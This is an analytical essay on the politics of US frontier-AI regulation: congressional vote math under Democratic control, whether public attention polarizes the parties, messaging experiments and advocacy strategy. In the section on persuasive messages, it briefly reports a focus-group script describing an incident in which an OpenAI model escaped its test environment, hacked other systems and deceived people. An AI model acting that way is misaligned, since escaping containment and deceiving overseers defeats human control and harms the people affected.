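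Both parties disagree internally about AI, but these disagreements aren't equally strong evidence against a partisan split. Democrats argue mostly about which rules to write, while Republicans argue about whether to write binding rules at all, and those who want them face opposition from their own president. A party can be divided in private and still vote together, especially when its leader threatens a veto. Hawley's dissent would be stronger evidence against a partisan split if ten other Republican senators joined him in supporting a bill that Trump opposed.

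National leaders seem to have begun dividing along party lines over AI, but this hasn't gone far among other politicians. In 1997, a united Senate vote on climate change hid disagreements that emerged once Democrats proposed costly rules, and the 99–1 vote on state AI laws could also have hidden disagreements. A recorded vote on mandatory AI testing, held after Trump had taken a clear position, would be much better evidence of where Republicans stand.

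### What Democratic control changes

When Democrats take over both chambers of Congress in January 2027, they will decide which AI bills get hearings and votes. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, who is due to chair the Commerce Committee, has published a framework that calls for "constant oversight" of frontier models by the government and independent experts. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill has been pending in that committee since 2025.

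Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) reports plans for bills on independent testing, developers' liability and data centers' effect on electricity prices. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, named energy costs among his priorities for the year. Prioritizing energy costs is sensible for a party that wants to please voters, but it could use up floor time and delay legislation on frontier models.

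Committee chairs can also force executives to testify and companies to hand over documents. Casar wants AI executives to answer questions under oath. In October, Zoe Lofgren of California and other senior House Democrats asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX to describe their security practices and report cases where their systems had acted in ways the designers didn't intend. From January, Democratic chairs can back such requests with subpoenas, and Trump can't veto an investigation.

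Passing laws is harder because Democrats need four Republican senators to end a filibuster, plus one more for each Democratic senator who won't support the bill. If five progressives rejected a bill as too weak, its sponsors would need nine Republicans. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take at least 11 Republican senators and, if Democrats hold 258 House seats, 32 Republican representatives.

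Observers disagree about whether those votes exist. Basu wrote in September that a consensus on federal regulation was almost unimaginable that year and probably until early 2029, whoever won Congress. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, published the day after the election, Hashim (2026) predicted that a bill with tough standards and mandatory testing would pass in the first few months of 2027. He expected Republicans to be more willing to defy Trump after their defeat, and thought Trump himself might sign such a bill.

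Hashim's prediction also assumed that preemption of state laws would be narrowed but kept. The bills Democrats have written since then leave stronger state laws in place, so they omit the concession Republican leaders want most. Democrats might still offer that concession in negotiations, but the unions and civil liberties groups that attacked Trahan's draft would probably object again.

Democrats could also add AI rules to a bill that Congress has to pass every year, as Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, suggested to Reuters. Trump would then have to accept the rules or veto the whole bill. In December 2020 he vetoed one such bill, the annual defense bill, partly because it didn't repeal a law that shields social media companies from lawsuits. Congress overrode him nine days later, with most Republican senators voting to override.

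## Does making AI a bigger issue help regulation or split the parties?

Supporters of AI regulation already have most of the public on their side, but few people choose a candidate because of AI. The obvious remedy is to make AI a bigger issue. But that could backfire if three claims are true:

1. Legislators are more likely to act on an issue when voters care about it.
2. The more attention an issue gets, the more reason the parties have to take opposite sides.
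3. When the parties take opposite sides, laws that need votes from both of them fail.

A campaign that draws attention to AI would then make Congress more likely to vote on a bill but make the bill less likely to pass. Suppose that without a campaign, Congress has a 20% chance of voting on a testing bill, and a bill that gets a vote has a 60% chance of winning enough support from both parties to pass. The chance of a law is 0.2 × 0.6, or 12%. If a campaign triples the chance of a vote to 60% but divides the parties, halving the chance of passage to 30%, the chance of a law rises to 18%, and the campaign is still worthwhile. But if the division cut the chance of passage to 10%, the chance of a law would fall to 6%.

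### Does attention divide the parties?

Legislators seem to respond to public attention. Lax and Phillips found that majorities in American states got the policies they wanted more often on salient issues. But public attention isn't always necessary for legislation, since Congress passes many laws that hardly any voters follow. It probably matters more for frontier AI, because legislators need a reason to pass binding rules that some companies oppose.

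It is less certain that attention divides the parties. In *Non-Party Government*, Curry and Lee examined votes on laws that Congress passed between 1973 and 2016. On average, most of the House minority party voted against 32% of landmark laws. For all laws, the figure was below 15% in most Congresses. Landmark laws were more divisive, but most of the minority party still supported about two-thirds of them. These figures leave out bills that failed, including any that failed because of the attention they drew.

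Some recent laws passed with votes from both parties even though they were in the news for weeks. David Leonhardt of The New York Times, quoted on a Claremont McKenna College blog, lists laws on infrastructure, semiconductor chips, gun violence, same-sex marriage and the forced sale of TikTok.

Public awareness of AI and concern about its risks rose between 2022 and 2023, yet Hatz and colleagues saw signs that the party gap among local officials was narrowing. Despite its headline, Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (June 2024) described a dispute mostly within Silicon Valley. More recently, NBC News' *AI becomes a political wedge issue, creating odd bedfellows across parties* described AI as dividing each party internally rather than dividing the parties from each other.

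The party gap has grown most clearly in how people rate AI companies. The Washington Times notes that this gap opened as a new administration took office and promoted AI, which fits Frances Lee's finding that senators divide more once a president takes up an issue. Public attention gives party leaders a motive to take sides, but voters may not divide until the leaders do.

### Can one party pass a law alone?

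Curry and Lee also examined how often majority parties in Congress get what they want. They used leaders' opening speeches and the bill numbers reserved for party priorities to list 254 goals that majorities set between 1985 and 2016. The majorities got most of what they wanted on 20% of these goals and nothing on 49%.

On only ten goals, or 4%, the majority got most of what it wanted even though most of the other party opposed it in both chambers and none of that party's top leaders endorsed it. One was the Affordable Care Act. In nine of the ten, the majority's party also held the presidency, and the tenth was a set of budget rules that didn't need the president's signature. None of them is a precedent for Democrats passing an AI law by themselves in 2027 or 2028, while Trump can veto it.

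In 86% of the cases where majorities did pass something, at least one of the other party's top leaders had endorsed it. In the Niskanen Center's *Unified or Divided Government*, Curry and Lee argue that bills now tend to pass by large bipartisan majorities or not at all, because a majority party can rarely win over just the few extra votes it needs. Democrats will need four Republican senators to end a filibuster in 2027, and these may be hard to find if Republican leaders oppose the bill. John Thune's views may therefore matter more than those of any moderate. Thune, the Republican leader, sponsored a draft on testing with Amy Klobuchar in September.

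Since 2016 each party has passed large laws without the other's votes, but mainly through budget reconciliation, which almost certainly can't be used for AI licensing. The claim that AI rules need votes from both parties is therefore the strongest of the three, at least until 2029.

### Working quietly

In 2021 Simon Bazelon and Matthew Yglesias argued on the policy site Slow Boring that Congress often passes bipartisan laws because the public isn't paying attention. They called this "Secret Congress". A Republican who votes for a well-known bill may give a Democratic president a victory and lose her next primary over it, but she risks little by supporting a bill voters have never heard of. Their examples include a rewrite of federal education law, a ban on plastic microbeads in cosmetics and $35 billion for clean energy research.

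They advise supporters to find sponsors in both parties, keep the president out of it and avoid labels associated with one party. The clean energy measure also reduced the use of hydrofluorocarbons, but its supporters didn't present it as a climate bill. Two years later, 27 Republican senators voted against a treaty amendment to limit the same gases. Supporters of an AI measure might follow this model by finding a Republican sponsor, presenting the measure as cybersecurity and passing it as part of the annual defense bill.

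It is hard to tell whether obscurity helps bills pass. Brown Political Review's *The Allure of Hidden Bipartisanship* points out that uncontroversial bills would pass easily anyway and give reporters little to write about. Suppose Congress passes half of 100 uncontroversial bills and a tenth of 100 controversial ones, regardless of news coverage. Reporters cover ten of the uncontroversial bills and 90 of the controversial ones. Of the 100 bills they ignore, 46 pass (45 uncontroversial and one controversial), compared with 14 of the 100 they cover (five uncontroversial and nine controversial). The ignored bills pass at more than three times the rate of the covered ones, even though coverage had no effect.

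Low public attention also gives organized companies an advantage, as Culpepper found in his study of takeover rules. *Frankensteins Bills*, a thesis on laws in France, the United States and the European Union, argues that legislators use the less noticed parts of a bill to accommodate interest groups, because voters mostly judge its title and main provisions. Safety advocates can use these parts of a bill, but so can AI companies' allies, who tried to add preemption to the defense bill this way.

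Private talks don't always serve industry, though. Brookings' *The Limits of Legislative Transparency* describes senators who negotiated a deal in private and then debated the bill openly in committee and on the floor, where it won a bipartisan supermajority. The Brookings analysts think secrecy can help produce a compromise but isn't enough on its own.

Quiet work is best for measures that companies would tolerate, such as more money for government evaluators or a duty to report serious incidents. It is poorly suited to licensing, which companies would notice at once even if voters didn't. Keeping the president out would also be difficult because he talks about AI regularly and has to sign the bill.

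### Mobilizing the public

Other supporters of regulation want as many people as possible to demand it. PauseAI organizes protests calling for a halt to the development of more powerful models. ControlAI asks people to write to their representatives and briefs legislators directly. By December 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed ControlAI's call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. That is a measurable result, but politicians risk little by signing a statement, and the British government still hadn't introduced its promised bill.

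The case for mobilization relies heavily on earlier movements. *Effective AI Outreach* credits groups such as Fridays for Future and Extinction Rebellion with making climate policies like the Paris Agreement possible. But countries adopted that agreement in 2015, three years before either group began. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) cites better evidence, a count of nearly 300 American interest groups that researchers credit with a policy change since 1945. However, the count doesn't show how many groups tried and failed.

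The main objection is that a mass movement can make an issue partisan, especially if its members mostly come from one party. Campaigners can reduce this risk by focusing on particular legislators. A few dozen calls from constituents have changed how legislators voted, so forty callers in a Republican district could make AI salient to their representative without starting a national fight between the parties. This works best when a vote is near and the representative hasn't yet taken a position.

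### Which messages change people's minds?

Some critics say talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines and short summaries about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing.

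Headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. When the third experiment used a ten-point scale, the increase was 0.31, which could be due to chance given how many effects the researchers tested. The headlines didn't consistently reduce concern about bias, misinformation or lost jobs, which people thought more likely than catastrophe, whatever they had read. Campaigners can probably talk about both kinds of risk, but a few headlines won't alarm many people.

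Fear of AI doesn't necessarily lead people to support regulating it. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* summarizes Roniger's Oxford master's dissertation, which studied 1,200 Americans. Fear was a major driver of support for a pause in AI development, but convincing people that regulation would work seemed even more important in building support for regulation. Republicans in the study saw more risk than Democrats but were less supportive of regulation, so more warnings might do little to win them over.

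A pilot study by Noah Wilson found larger effects. After reading a three-minute article on superintelligence, 52% of participants said they had become moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 56% said they had become moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. These figures are probably too high, because participants were judging their own change of mind and could easily guess from the persuasive article what the researcher hoped to hear.

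*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that readings on AI safety had no clear effect on the views of the 111 AI experts surveyed. Their concern rose slightly after the readings, but the increase could have been due to chance. A sample that small could also miss a modest effect.

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages about AI, covering six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each person saw 15 random sets of four messages and chose which message in each set was most likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition, and which was least likely. Messages about jobs and children did best. Messages about extinction did worst overall and ranked last or second to last in most groups. Messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

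This method ranks messages against each other, so one theme has to come last even if all six are persuasive. Each theme also had only three messages, and one unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the mental health score. The researchers work for advocacy and campaign organizations, though they had no obvious reason to want messages about extinction to fail. Their result agrees with Hoes and Gilardi's finding that people worry more about immediate harms.

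A real incident may persuade people who aren't convinced by predictions. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August in which people turned a dial to show how they felt about each part of a script. In the first round, warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. The second script replaced those warnings with an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped its test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, many were horrified, and they no longer saw warnings about future risks as fearmongering.

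Engagious also changed other parts of the script between rounds, and focus groups can't reliably measure the size of an effect. But conservatives in both rounds reacted better to specific measures, such as incident reports or a kill switch, than to "more regulation". Together with Roniger's results, this suggests campaigners should tell Republicans what a rule would do and why it would work.

There is less evidence about who should deliver the message. In the Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism*, voters agreed more with statements by Pope Leo XIV and Josh Hawley than with one by Marc Andreessen. But the institute's *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* describes a quote test in which it removed the speakers' names. Such a test measures how much people like a statement, but can't show whether they would find it more persuasive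 from a pope than from an investor.

Sophia Pink's experiment on Covid-19 vaccines is a better guide because it varied the speakers' party, and unvaccinated Republicans responded better to Republicans. In May 2026, Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in Trump's White House, and Ben Buchanan, who held a similar job under Biden, wrote a joint newspaper article calling for safety audits of frontier models, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). Readers of either party could see someone from their own side supporting the audits.

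### Starting from concerns voters already have

If people care more about jobs and children than about losing control of AI, campaigners could start with jobs and children. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes objections to AI from across the political spectrum, over issues including harm to children, unemployment, copyright and theology. Trippenbach and colleagues found that hardly anyone searched online for "AI regulation" until August 2025, when the press reported on teenagers who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots.

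These concerns differ in how well they unite the parties and lead to political action. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people worried about their jobs but often thought it was up to them to retrain. Penta Group's *Both Parties Agree on AI, Just Not Why* finds that anxiety about AI replacing workers has begun to divide by party. Its figures also show a party gap of 11 points on where to build data centers and 12 on requiring safety reviews of new models. A campaign about data centers would therefore start with about as much partisan disagreement as one about safety reviews, but with angrier supporters.

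The main objection is that a law about children or data centers may do nothing about frontier risks. A company can check users' ages and pay for its own power lines and still release a model that helps someone build a biological weapon. Legislators who have passed a popular law on chatbots may also feel they have dealt with AI.

Campaigners can partly answer this objection by choosing rules that cover both kinds of harm. A law that makes developers liable for what their models do could help the parents of a harmed teenager as well as the victims of a cyberattack. The Institute for Family Studies found that Trump voters in Republican states favor candidates who would hold AI companies liable. A duty to report serious incidents could also cover both kinds of harm. In Engagious' first round, people supported all six proposed measures, including government testing, whether or not they worried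 about catastrophe, so campaigners don't have to win an argument about extinction first.

Making AI a bigger public issue works best as a strategy when its advocates also help write the bill. If they only stir up public anger, the sponsors can satisfy voters with a ban on certain chatbots and leave out the advocates' other proposals.

### Letting one party take the lead

Some of the most important American laws came from one party. A party that adopts an issue can use everything it controls, including hearings, state governments and federal agencies, even when it can't pass a federal law. Democratic-controlled California, New York and Illinois have already passed laws on frontier AI. A party that campaigns on AI would also give voters a clear choice between candidates, which they mostly lacked in 2026.

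The opportunities are rare, though. Different parties have controlled Congress and the presidency about three-quarters of the time since 1980, according to the Miller Center's *The Continuing Necessity for Bipartisanship*. Democrats can't hold both again before January 2029, and even then they would need 60 senators or a change to the filibuster.

The next government may also undo AI regulation. Republicans ended much of Biden's climate law within three years. They failed to repeal the Affordable Care Act in 2017, partly because millions of people would have lost health insurance. An AI testing rule would be more like the climate law, since few voters would notice if it disappeared. Companies that had already paid to comply might defend it, but only if they expected their rivals to benefit from repeal.

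Advocates disagree about whether to accept a partisan champion. *Preventing AI Safety Politicization* says, "We want to prevent any group from becoming the symbolic 'owner' of AI Safety." It recommends seeking statements from experts on both sides and keeping some distance from left-leaning campaigns about biased AI, without appearing to oppose them. Leicht, in *The Flood*, wants donors who care about safety to support candidates across the political spectrum. He warns that money that flows "too narrowly and visibly" provokes opponents.

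By contrast, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, want politicians to set themselves apart more clearly on AI. They complained in The Guardian that "few leaders are taking a strong stand. It’s time for that to change." They were responding to Trump's order against state AI laws, in which they thought he had sided with industry lobbyists against consumers.

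The disagreement depends largely on whether AI will become partisan anyway. If it will, staying neutral gives up one party's enthusiasm and gains little in return. Jacobson and colleagues give some reason to think partisanship isn't inevitable. They conclude that the early agreement on AI in the states came from advocates' choices, such as which problem to emphasize, rather than from the technology itself. But those advocates worked before a president had taken a side.

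For now, it seems better for supporters of federal AI regulation to avoid siding with one party, because a law needs Republican votes until at least 2029. Supporters can still turn to one party later, but regaining bipartisan support after that would be much harder. The case for a partisan champion is stronger in a state where one party has firm control.

### What a new scare would change

A serious AI incident would make AI more salient without anyone paying for a campaign. It might also make future risks more believable to conservatives, as the Hugging Face story did in the focus groups. Lundgren and Tallberg compare AI to nuclear energy, where support for regulation has shifted with prominent events and with how risky people think it is.

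A shocking event can produce a bipartisan law even on a divisive subject. In May 2022 a gunman murdered 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. A month later, 15 Republican senators helped pass a gun law. It required closer background checks on buyers under 21, but not the checks on all private sales that most Americans wanted. The narrower text probably helped it pass, because the Senate had rejected a broader bill after the Sandy Hook shooting, which drew at least as much attention.

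Congress also tends to take up an existing bill. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating drug companies since 1959, and his bill was in trouble in July 1962 when Americans learned that thalidomide, a sedative sold mainly abroad, had caused thousands of severe birth defects. Congress passed the bill that October without a dissenting vote. It required companies to prove that a drug worked before selling it, although the problem with thalidomide was safety. By then Kefauver had lost his original provisions, which were meant to lower drug prices.

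But a scare wouldn't remove the filibuster or the president's veto. It could even divide the parties, depending on the details. If an American model caused a disaster while Trump was president, Democrats would have reason to blame his policies and Republicans to defend them. If a Chinese model caused it, many politicians would argue for building AI faster. After the incidents of summer 2026, members of both parties wrote bills in September, but none had become law by early December.

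A scare would therefore make mobilization easier but quiet work on the main bill almost impossible. Supporters would still need Republican votes. Public attention may also fade within months, which is not long enough to define an advanced model, choose who tests it and settle the fight over state laws. Supporters would need to have negotiated those points with Republicans before the incident.
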